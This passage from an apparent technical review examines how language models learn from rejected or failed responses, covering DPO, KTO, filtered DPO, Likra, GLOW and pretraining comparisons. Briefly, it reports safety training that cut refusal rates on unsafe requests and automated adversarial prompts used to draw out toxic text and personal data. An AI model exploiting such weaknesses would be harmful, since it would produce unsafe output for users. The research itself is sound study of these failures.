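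loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · log[π(y_good)/π_ref(y_good)] − β · log[π(y_bad)/π_ref(y_bad)].

The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), so a training step moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_good) − ∇ log π(y_bad)].

The term for the good response is the same as in SFT, and the term for the bad response is gradient ascent on the SFT loss. Both have the weight σ(−m), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy raises the odds of the good response against the bad one. When those odds reach 100 times their starting value, the weight is 0.01 at β = 1 but still 0.39 at β = 0.1.

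For the pair A and B in the example, a step raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount, and doesn't change C's. One step of size 1 at β = 1 raises A's probability from 30% to 52%, lowers B's from 60% to 38%, and leaves C's at about 10%.

In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues examined what the loss terms for good and bad responses each contribute over a whole DPO run. They trained Pythia-2.8B on a public preference dataset and recorded the finished model's answers to new prompts. They then calculated, at each saved checkpoint, whether each term was moving the model towards those answers. On prompts from a related but different dataset, the good responses moved the model towards its final answers early in training, and the bad responses did so later. On prompts like those in training, the good responses contributed most of this movement throughout.

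Removing the bad-response term early in training or the good-response term late lowered the model's win rate, even though each term was moving the model away from its final answers at that stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that each term restrains the other. If so, bad responses do more in DPO than show the model what to avoid.

Plain DPO gives up the advantages that justified a reward model in the previous example. It trains only on recorded pairs, so it gets no scores for new responses and no feedback on the policy's current mistakes. It can also over-optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score for DPO and similar methods, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fitted the results.

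### When the preferred response also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of the two responses only through their ratio. The loss is the same whether the model gives the preferred response a probability of 60% and the other 6%, or 0.6% and 0.06%, though in the second case more than 99% of its responses are something else. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement".

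This can't happen to A in the three-response example, where each response has its own logit, but in a real model the logits share parameters. The model computes an internal state, which is a list of numbers, and multiplies it by another list for each token to get that token's logit. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between the two tokens' lists.

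Suppose each list has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1), which points towards less emphasis but also towards more agreement. A step in that direction lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1.75, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. If only the internal state changes, the probabilities are:

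| Token | Before | After a step of size 1 | After a step of size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 80% | 73% | 28% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Yes | 10% | 25% | 71% |

The training has succeeded by its own measure, since "No" is now far more likely than "Never", but the model usually says "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and trained it with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of one-word answers. The table shows how far the probability of the preferred answer fell, averaged over ten prompts:

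| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | none |

The large fall in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes". Displacement is harmful when the probability moves to a response with a different meaning, which happened mostly when the preferred and rejected answers were similar.

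The same problem undermined safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers each to a set of unsafe requests, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the requests before training and 33.4% afterwards. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. On more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of another, and probability shifted to compliant answers.

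Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states to find the pairs responsible. On subsets of a public dataset, training on pairs with higher scores reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on pairs with low scores increased it. The number of characters that differed between the two responses did not predict the effect. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

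A near-miss B is informative because it resembles A, but pairs of similar responses are also the most likely to cause displacement. A reward model can learn from such a pair with less risk, because what it learns doesn't directly change what the policy writes. Razin and colleagues think displacement may usually be harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has often worked well.

### KTO: training without pairs

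Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely come in pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted the idea of DPO to single labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With u = log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], the loss, as *SLIME* (2026) writes it, is

- for a good response: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(u − z₀))]
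- for a bad response: λ_U · σ(β(u − z₀))

The reference point z₀ reflects how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training raises good responses above this point and pushes bad ones below it. The developer can correct an imbalance between good and bad records with the weights λ_D and λ_U. In the example, where 30% of records are good and 70% are bad, setting λ_D to 2.33 times λ_U would give the two groups equal weight.

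The push is strongest near the reference point and weakens in both directions. At β = 1 and z₀ = 0, it falls to 4% of its initial strength once a response is 100 times less likely than before, so KTO avoids the runaway effect of gradient ascent. It is equally weak for a bad response that has become 100 times more likely, which limits the harm from wrong labels but could also leave a persistent error uncorrected.

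Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO needs as many good responses as bad ones. They took a dataset of pairs and discarded up to 90% of the good responses, leaving as few as one for every ten bad ones. Llama-7B trained with KTO on the remaining data matched or exceeded the same model trained with DPO on all the pairs. Most of the bad responses no longer had a good counterpart, so either they were useful without one or the remaining good responses were enough on their own. Training a model on only those good responses would show which explanation is right.

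On prompts that have no good response at all, KTO has the same limits as the unlikelihood loss and NPO.

### Poor text in the pairs

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO and reinforcement learning perform when trained on pairs in which even the better response is poor, in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. They made two datasets that differed in the quality of the text, and a gold reward model labelled every pair correctly in both. In the high-quality dataset, the preferred response was the best of 16 samples. In the mixed one, half the pairs were made that way, and the other half were two samples with the better one preferred.

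They trained a model with 160 million parameters on each dataset, five times with each method. DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same pairs did about equally well on both. The difference comes from DPO's gradient, which raises the probability of B when B is preferred to C, whereas a reward model learns only that B deserves a higher score than C. The reward-model method was more stable, but its final scores were similar to DPO's.

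Morimura and colleagues argue that poor responses labelled as preferred do more damage than good responses labelled as rejected. A policy trained away from one good response can usually write another, but raising the probability of a poor response lowers the probability of all the good ones.

Their remedy, filtered DPO, uses a reward model to decide which pairs to discard. Before each pass over the data, the policy writes a new response to every prompt. If the reward model scores the new response above the pair's preferred response, the developer discards the pair. In the example, a developer with an accurate reward model would keep the pairs in which A is preferred and discard the pair of B and C whenever the policy wrote A. The policy has a 30% chance of writing A at first, and that chance grows as training proceeds.

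With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on the mixed data matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality data. Morimura and colleagues also tested it on two sets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, replacing three quarters of the original responses with text from a 2.8-billion-parameter model:

| Data | Method | Gold score | Win rate against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
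| Helpfulness | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpfulness | Filtered DPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
| Harmlessness | Filtered DPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

The agreement between the gold score and GPT-4o makes it less likely that the method only exploited one scorer. The results are averages of three runs with small models, and filtering requires training a reward model and generating new responses. Filtered DPO also uses only the preferred response to decide whether to discard a pair. It can therefore discard an informative rejected response because the preferred one was mediocre, and keep a pair whose rejected response adds little information.

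## How much do bad examples add, and which ones teach the most?

Most methods update the same parameters on good and bad responses at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the bad ones contributed. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two effects by training one model on right answers and another on wrong ones.

### One model for right answers and one for wrong answers

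They used ARC-Challenge, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, with 6,615 training questions and 1,172 test questions. Both models started from Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. Each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training changes while the base model stays fixed. The positive adapter learned to produce the right answer, and the negative adapter learned to produce a wrong option chosen at random. Both were trained with ordinary SFT, so the loss didn't explicitly penalize any answer.

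To answer a test question q, the software scores each option a by the difference between two log-probabilities:

score = log p₊(a | q) − log p₋(a | q).

Here p₊ comes from the positive model and p₋ from the negative one. Hamdan and Yuret call the combination Likra, short for likelihood ratio.

In one question about which substance is a compound, the options include table salt (right) and salt water (wrong). Suppose the positive model gives table salt a probability of 30% and salt water 40%, while the negative model gives them 20% and 60%. The positive model alone would choose salt water. Dividing the positive model's probability by the negative model's gives 1.5 for table salt and 0.67 for salt water, so Likra chooses table salt.

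Hamdan and Yuret also tested two other models and a second benchmark, HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best continuation of a short description. The table shows accuracy:

| Model | Test | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
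| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, when Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by nearly 15 points with only eight more updates. Doubling the number of right answers raised the SFT model's accuracy by less than one point on average.

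The extra training data cannot explain the difference, because accuracy rose in much the same way when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive model with the untrained base model, so that fine-tuning used only wrong answers. On this test, a few hundred wrong answers raised accuracy more than thousands of right ones did.

### Did the wrong answers unlock knowledge?

Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't supply the facts needed to answer more than a thousand new questions. They suggest that the base model must already have learned many of the right answers, but also assigns a lot of probability to plausible wrong ones.

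To support this, they tracked how each model's probabilities changed on the test questions. The positive model made right answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of the most tempting wrong ones. The negative model made those wrong answers much more likely and the right ones less likely, even though its fine-tuning data contained no right answers.

Part of the gain may simply come from canceling out the effect of familiar wording. A language model gives familiar phrases a high probability whether or not they answer the question. The test software averages the log-probability over the characters in an answer, which corrects for length but not for familiarity. If familiar wording makes an option ten times as likely under both models, that factor cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, and the ranking improves without either model learning anything about which answers are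 true.

The negative model may also have learned to recognize wrong options by how they are written. This is a particular risk with HellaSwag, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. Training both adapters on the answers without the questions would measure how well they can identify right answers from the wording alone, but Hamdan and Yuret do not report such a test.

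The low starting accuracy may also partly reflect the test format, in which the model never sees the four options together. "Water" would be a good answer to the question about compounds, but giving it probability doesn't help the model choose between table salt and salt water. The negative model learns from the wrong options in the training questions what kinds of answers appear on the test.

Likra also only ranks answers it is given. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that it can't easily write text, and suggest using it to check answers or detect false statements. The result is therefore closer to the evidence on reward models than to the evidence on training a policy. But Askell and colleagues found that reward models had little advantage over imitation when answers were simply right or wrong, perhaps because their imitation models already knew Python well.

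### Near-misses and unrelated answers

Hamdan and Yuret then compared three kinds of wrong answer. For the question about compounds, they were:

- a near-miss, "salt water", from the same question
- an irrelevant answer, "reduce the energy requirements", from another science question
- an unrelated answer, "is playing the piano", from HellaSwag

The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped. But even the unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66.3% for the model trained only on right answers.

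The ratio suggests why nonsense might help. If the wrong answers have nothing to do with the questions, a well-fitted negative model ignores the question and estimates only how common the answer's wording is. The score then becomes

log [p₊(a | q) / p₋(a)],

which measures how much more likely the answer is after this question than in general. That corrects for familiar wording without teaching the model anything about particular mistakes.

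On this account, cancelling the effect of wording could explain the four points gained from unrelated answers. The other eleven points required wrong answers written for the same question. That gain could come from the model getting better at telling true answers from tempting false ones, from the style of the wrong options, or from both. The division into four and eleven points is approximate, because text from HellaSwag also differs in style from the science answers.

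### Producing plausible mistakes on purpose

Most failed solutions to a mathematics problem aren't near-misses. Some break off or wander away from the question. In the study mentioned earlier, Di and colleagues trained a separate model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and reversed the usual reward for correctness:

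| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct format, wrong answer | 1 + λ_r · R + λ_c · Q |
| Correct format, right answer | λ_c · Q |
| Faulty format | −1 |

R is a reward model's score for the solution, Q is another language model's rating of the reasoning, and both range from 0 to 1. The weights λ_r and λ_c control how much R and Q count. The format rule prevents the model from earning the reward by leaving out the answer or writing something the checker can't parse.

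The reward model scored the generator's finished solutions close to correct ones and ordinary failures much lower. This is weak evidence that the solutions were plausible, because the generator had been trained to raise those same scores. Another model classified the mistakes and found mostly faulty logic in the ordinary failures, while the generator's solutions more often applied a wrong fact or theorem within an orderly argument.

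Di and colleagues used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. They started from models that had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table averages accuracy over seven tests. The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight:

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
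|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3% | 36.4% | 26.8% |
| DPO, ordinary failures rejected | 44.4% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| DPO, failures from a generator trained with a language model as judge | 44.2% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| DPO, plausible failures rejected | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.3% |

The plausible failures improved the three models by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03%, which does not match these scores. They also emphasize the larger Qwen model's rise from 11.0% to 14.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The competition has 30 problems, so the model solved about one more.

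The choice of failures mattered more than these gains suggest. On the smaller Qwen model, replacing ordinary failures with plausible ones raised the average by five points, because the ordinary failures had made the model considerably worse. For a model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning, these results are stronger evidence that ordinary failures can do harm than that plausible ones help much.

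Di and colleagues also removed parts of the generator's reward, then ran DPO on a Qwen2.5-7B model that had not received the extra reinforcement learning. With the full reward, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 33.3% to 34.5%. When the reward no longer required a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 27.0%, probably because many of the rejected solutions were now correct. That fall of six points is large, even though Morimura and colleagues had argued that rejecting good responses does less damage than preferring poor ones.

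Checking answers therefore matters more as the mistakes become harder to spot. Training on a near-miss pair can also cause the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found, where the preferred response loses probability along with the rejected one. The generated solutions don't necessarily have this problem, because they can look as good as correct ones and still use quite different words.

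### Imitating failed reasoning

Pushing failures down isn't the only way to learn from them. Tian and colleagues used SFT to imitate failed solutions without any label, and their models became better at other subjects than models trained on correct solutions. The size of this advantage depended on where the failures came from. The table shows the average advantage of wrong solutions over correct ones, in percentage points, across five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters:

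| Training questions | Tests outside the training subject | Advantage of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | General reasoning | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | Planning and medicine | 4.1 |
| General knowledge | Mathematics | 2.0 |
| General knowledge | Planning and medicine | 1.4 |

Up to 71% of the "wrong" mathematics solutions may have been right, which adds to the earlier doubt about that data. That share was classified as "Evaluation System" errors, which the classification instructions define as a wrong answer key or a failure to read a correct answer. In the general-knowledge data, the category accounted for only 23% of the mistakes.

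The general-knowledge data are therefore a better test of learning from genuine mistakes. They show a much smaller advantage, which came mainly from the smaller models. For the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, training on wrong solutions and training on correct ones gave results within one point of each other on both groups of outside tests.

The correct and wrong solutions may also have come from different questions, since Tian and colleagues do not describe matching them by question. Wrong solutions tend to come from harder questions, which could give a model more varied practice even if it learned nothing from the mistakes themselves. Comparing a correct and a wrong solution to each question would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the mistakes.

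The models' outputs suggest that they learned a different way of working. After training on wrong mathematics solutions, a model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often and wrote fewer numbers. Its average uncertainty about the next token was about a third higher on mathematics problems. Models trained on wrong solutions were also more likely to find a right answer outside the training subject when given 4 to 32 attempts. Considering more alternatives could help with unfamiliar questions, even if the solutions used in training were wrong.

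Tian and colleagues then developed a weighting method, GLOW, that uses correct and wrong solutions together without labels. After each pass over the data, it gives a solution the weight

w = α · [1 − σ(β · Δ)],

where Δ is how much the loss on that solution fell since the previous pass, and α and β are positive constants. At α = 1 and β = 12, a solution on which the loss stayed the same has a weight of 0.50, and one on which it fell by 0.1 has a weight of 0.23. Training thus concentrates on solutions the model is learning slowly, and most of those with the highest weights early in training were wrong.

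Using GLOW instead of ordinary SFT on the same mixture of mathematics data raised Qwen2.5-7B's average mathematics score from 52.7% to 55.2% and its general reasoning score from 65.6% to 67.3%. Both scores were also higher than those from training on wrong solutions alone. But GLOW gives a high weight to anything that is hard to learn, so if a dataset contains abusive or false responses, it could teach the model to imitate them.

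### Reinforcement learning from failures alone

A developer can also let a model attempt problems, then train it only to make its failed responses less likely, ignoring the successes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied this approach. According to Wang and colleagues' study of negative learning, the paper found that suppressing wrong responses can move a model towards better alternatives without any good examples.

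The three-response example shows how this is possible. The model starts with a 30% probability of giving the sound response A, 60% for the plausible but wrong response B and 10% for the abusive response C. It samples one response, and if that response is B or C, training takes a gradient ascent step of size 1 to make it less likely. Averaged over the possible samples, the step raises A's logit by 0.21 and lowers B's by 0.18 and C's by 0.03. Applying this average step raises A's probability to about 38%, lowers B's to 52% and leaves C's at about 10%.

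When a model samples its own responses, training only on failures gives exactly the same average update as training only on successes. Training only on failures means rewarding success with 0 and failure with −1. These rewards are one point lower than the 1 and 0 used to train only on successes, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update. Failures provide information about successes because every response that isn't a failure is a success.

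The two approaches differ in practice because each update uses a limited number of samples. With the starting probabilities, four samples are all wrong 24% of the time. When that happens, training on successes does nothing, but training on failures still changes the model. Once the model is right 95% of the time, four samples are all right 81% of the time. Training on failures then usually has no effect, while training on successes keeps reinforcing whichever correct solutions the model happened to write. That may make its solutions less varied, as happened with the success-only method in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

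Using every failure can also backfire, as it did in those experiments on problems with no correct solution. If a model assigns almost no probability to a right answer, making its failures less likely mostly makes other failures more likely. The average steps also stop being equal when training uses old logs, because the current model would produce the recorded responses at different rates.

### Following negative updates through a whole run

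A single training step against a bad response moves probability to the most likely alternatives, but later steps may undo this, especially when the model is also learning from good responses. Wang and colleagues tracked the effect through training with endpoint probing, the method behind their DPO results described earlier. They took the finished model's answers to new prompts as the endpoints, and scored each saved version of the model by how strongly its next update would move it towards those answers.

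If L is the loss used in training and L_end is the average negative log-probability of the endpoints, then

score = ∇L_end · ∇L.

Each ∇ is the list of slopes of a loss with respect to all the model's parameters. The dot means multiplying matching slopes and adding the results. A positive score means that a small step to reduce L also makes the endpoints more likely. Slopes add up, so the scores for the good and bad responses sum to the score for the whole loss.

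Suppose the finished model answers A in the three-response example. At the start, the slopes of L_end for the logits of A, B and C are −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows the scores for three possible updates:

| Update | Slopes of the loss for A, B and C | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A | −0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Push B down by gradient ascent | −0.3, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.44 |
| Push C down by gradient ascent | −0.3, −0.6, 0.9 | −0.06 |

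Lowering C's probability has a slightly negative score because most of the freed probability goes to B. The developer may still want that update, since it removes abuse and the update that raises A can correct the shift toward B. A negative score therefore doesn't show that an update is harmful.

Wang and colleagues checked the calculation by applying single updates to copies of their models. The predicted and actual changes were almost perfectly correlated. They then measured training with negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses only bad responses. In two small Llama models, the updates moved towards the final answers at every version measured over 70 steps. The agreement weakened over time, so it might not hold in a longer run.

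### Brakes in DPO, counterweights in reinforcement learning

In the DPO run on Pythia-2.8B, the good responses at first moved the model towards its final answers to unfamiliar prompts, while the bad responses held it back. Later in the run, the two switched roles. Wang and colleagues saw the same switch in Qwen3-1.7B between steps 120 and 150, and still saw it when they sampled the final answers at random instead of always taking the most likely tokens.

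They link the late effect to DPO's ability to improve answers to unfamiliar prompts. The timing fits that idea, but the probe tracks the answers the model eventually gave, good or bad, so it can't show by itself that the bad responses caused better generalization.

The pattern was different in reinforcement learning. In PPO, which trains on responses the current model has just written, updates that raised the probability of well-rewarded tokens moved the model towards its final answers throughout training. Updates that lowered the probability of poorly rewarded tokens moved it away by slightly more, so the two nearly cancelled. The two kinds of update also opposed each other in GRPO when models called software functions, served simulated retail customers and solved mathematics problems. On mathematics, the updates that raised probabilities were stronger, so the net movement stayed towards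 the final answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative updates encourage exploration by keeping the model from settling too quickly on the responses it is currently most likely to give. Xiong and colleagues found greater variety under GRPO, which is consistent with this explanation. But the probe does not measure variety, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the updates lead to better alternatives.

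Two further experiments by Wang and colleagues, each a single run, suggest that the opposition depends on the loss and the source of the judgements as well as on who wrote the responses. Authorship could matter because bad samples from the current model resemble its final answers in style and wording, so training against them could make those answers less likely too. But when the team ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current model, they saw nearly the same exchange as with a fixed dataset. When they trained a model on its own responses with a stronger model judging each token, the negative updates moved towards the final answers throughout.

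### Changing the strength of negative updates

If bad responses have different effects at different stages, a developer might gain by changing their weight during training. Wang and colleagues tested this in DPO with the loss

loss = 2(1 − λ) · L₊ + 2λ · L₋,

where L₊ raises the preferred responses and L₋ lowers the rejected ones. At λ = ½, this is ordinary DPO. They increased λ from 0 to 1 over the course of training, so that the model first learned only from preferred responses and finally only from rejected ones.

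On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, while several alternative schedules won between 83.6% and 87.9%. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary DPO won 67.1% and the alternative schedules won between 69.5% and 77.5%. GPT-5.5 judged the answers without correction for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain. Because several schedules improved on ordinary DPO, the gain is less likely to come from one lucky setting.

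The results for PPO and GRPO are less informative about why negative updates help. All the selected schedules scored higher than the standard methods, but some strengthened the negative updates and others weakened them. The best setting for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model strengthened them by up to 80%, while the best setting for a 0.6-billion-parameter model weakened them by 10%. For Google's Gemma 4 model, the selected schedule never weakened them by more than 0.1%, which is too little to be a convincing cause of the improvement.

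## What did experiments find when several methods used the same data?

Most of the experiments described so far compared one method with one or two others, each on its own model and data. Four other studies ran several methods on the same data. Conditional training did well in both studies that included it, but filtering scored close to the best method in one and below plain SFT in the other. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in settings, starting models and labels, and less from the methods themselves.

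### Five methods in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, using plain imitation or one of five other methods: filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood loss, reward-weighted regression (RWR) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR). The models had three tasks:

- to avoid toxic text, as scored by a classifier
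- to avoid personal data, scored by the number of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character
- to write Python code that follows PEP8, a style guide

Filtering removed whole documents, while the other methods treated each sentence or line separately. Each trained model generated 4,096 samples without a prompt, and the researchers scored them with the same tools that had labelled the training text. To measure general ability, they calculated how far each model's distribution diverged from that of GPT-3 or, in the code task, from that of Codex, a programming model. A method is on the trade-off frontier if no other method does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

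Conditional training was the only method on the frontier in all three tasks. In the toxicity task it was the best on both measures. Its average toxicity score was 92% lower than that of plain imitation (0.0011 compared with 0.0141). Filtering produced the cleanest code and was otherwise competitive, but its models diverged furthest from the reference models on code and personal data. RWR and AWR did only slightly better than plain imitation, and their models lost general ability. The unlikelihood loss greatly reduced toxicity but helped little on the other two tasks.

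Divergence from GPT-3 is an imperfect measure of ability, since it favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3. The personal-data task has a similar problem. The detector counted any mention of a person, place or organization, so a model could improve its score by never mentioning Paris. Korbak and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from a benchmark called GLUE. The table shows the average scores:

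| Pretraining method | Models from the toxicity task | Models from the personal-data task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining | 53.4 | 53.4 |

Conditional training barely reduced performance on these tasks. In the personal-data column, the top four methods scored within one point of each other, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs.

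The result was different for programming. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems with automatic tests, filtering was the only method that matched plain imitation when a model had 100 attempts at each problem, although it looked worst on code by another measure of ability. Filtering, RWR and AWR all equalled or beat conditional training, and the unlikelihood loss came last.

### Prompts designed to cause bad responses

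Korbak and colleagues also tested what happens when a user tries to provoke the model, which samples written without a prompt don't show. They had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts meant to draw out insults, personal data or badly formatted code. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT received some of its most successful earlier prompts as examples and wrote more like them.

Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall. The unlikelihood loss was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. The worst prompt found for the imitation model produced responses with an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for the unlikelihood loss.

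The unlikelihood model gained this robustness but had very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage. This may be because training lowered the probability of every word in any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.08% chance of being toxic. Many harmless sentences must have exceeded that limit, so the model was learning to avoid a lot of ordinary language.

Conditional training also had weak points that don't show in the averages. In the personal-data task, the most damaging prompt against the conditional model was a list of email addresses, which scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the most damaging prompt against plain imitation. For all the methods, the average response score was still rising after ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done better.

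### The same methods in fine-tuning

Most developers start with a model that somebody else has pretrained. Korbak and colleagues tested whether these developers could still get the same benefits. They took the imitation model after half and after 90% of its training, and finished the training with each of the five methods.

Fine-tuning never matched conditional training from the start of pretraining. On personal data, where lower scores are better, the model that used labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for fine-tuning on the last 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 for fine-tuning on apparently 330 million. The paper's captions give that last token count, but its text says 3.3 billion, which appears to be an error. The fine-tuned models were also easier to attack. In the personal-data task, one round of adversarial prompts did as much damage to a fine-tuned model as ten rounds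 did to the model pretrained with labels.

Conditional training remained a good choice among the fine-tuning methods, but it had a drawback for small datasets. The developer has to add two new control tokens to the vocabulary, which the model has not been trained on. The model's ability and scores both became noticeably worse and took about 100 million tokens to recover, far more than a fine-tuning set of a few thousand responses contains. Labels written in ordinary words, like those in the agent experiments, don't require new tokens.

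Even the shorter fine-tuning run made up 10% of all training, whereas developers typically use 2% or less. The comparison also involved further training on web text, not on responses to users.

### Score conditioning and reinforcement learning

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* is closer to the usual situation. Researchers at NVIDIA fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on about 100,000 instructions and responses. They trained a reward model on public comparisons of chatbot answers and used it to score about 100,000 responses from both the fine-tuning data and the comparisons. They adjusted the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

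Starting from the fine-tuned model, they tried four methods. Filtering kept responses with scores above 0. RWR used β = 5. Reward conditioning wrote each score into the prompt as a number, and requested 5.0 at test time. The fourth method, PPO, used only the prompts from this dataset and generated its own responses, which the reward model scored during training. GPT-4 then graded the answers to 160 test prompts from 1 to 10:

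| Method | Vicuna questions | MT-bench questions | Average | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |
| SFT only | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | not listed |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |

Reward conditioning matched PPO with about 9% of the computing time. The difference of 0.04 between them is too small to be meaningful on 160 prompts. Conditioning on a score of 5.0 worked even though it was well above most of the recorded scores, which lay between −2.5 and 2.5. The model had also learned to associate low scores with bad replies. When a user asked how to manage time better and the prompt contained a score of −5.0, the model replied with a request for Python code about differential equations.

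People also ranked the answers, and rated reward conditioning and PPO about equal, followed by filtering, SFT and RWR. Filtering and SFT swap places compared with GPT-4's grades because a rank counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. When the researchers converted GPT-4's grades into ranks, filtering again came out ahead of SFT. Filtering must therefore have won narrowly on many prompts and lost badly on a few.

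Filtering was also at a disadvantage in this study, because it trained on fewer responses and for less than half as long as reward conditioning. Korbak and colleagues had given every method the same amount of training, which may be one reason filtering did so much better in their study.

### What the judges rewarded

The human raters judged how rich, clear and friendly each answer was, and GPT-4's instructions mentioned helpfulness, relevance and detail. Neither the raters nor GPT-4 had to check whether the answers were true.

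One prompt asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The reward-conditioned model's answer was 200 million, and it cited a report by a United Nations agency. The PPO model's answer was 70 billion a day, which is about 49 million a minute. At least one of these figures is badly wrong, but GPT-4 rated the first answer 9 out of 10 and praised its use of the report.

Length probably affected the grades as well. When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, the RWR model answered only "Technological progress", and the SFT model wrote one short sentence. The two leading models wrote at least a full paragraph. GPT-4's prompt also named the method behind each answer and listed reward conditioning first. The prompt included an instruction to ignore names, order and length, but GPT-4 may still have been influenced by them. The human ranking makes it unlikely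 that order or names explain the whole result, but length could still have affected that ranking because the people were looking for rich content.

In the three-response example, this kind of judge could easily prefer B, the plausible but wrong response, to A, the sound one. The study is good evidence that reward conditioning can follow a reward model as closely as PPO does, but much weaker evidence about which method would produce the most correct answers.

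### Why reward-weighted regression did so badly

RWR came last or nearly last in both studies, but the chosen settings made a poor result likely. With β = 5, a response with a score of 2.5 has a weight of 1.65 and one with a score of −2.5 has a weight of 0.61, so one of the best responses in the data counted less than three times as much as one of the worst. In the three-response example, a perfectly fitted model trained using RWR with β = 5 would produce A 35% of the time, B 57% and C, the abusive response, 8%, compared with 30%, 60% and 10% in the data.

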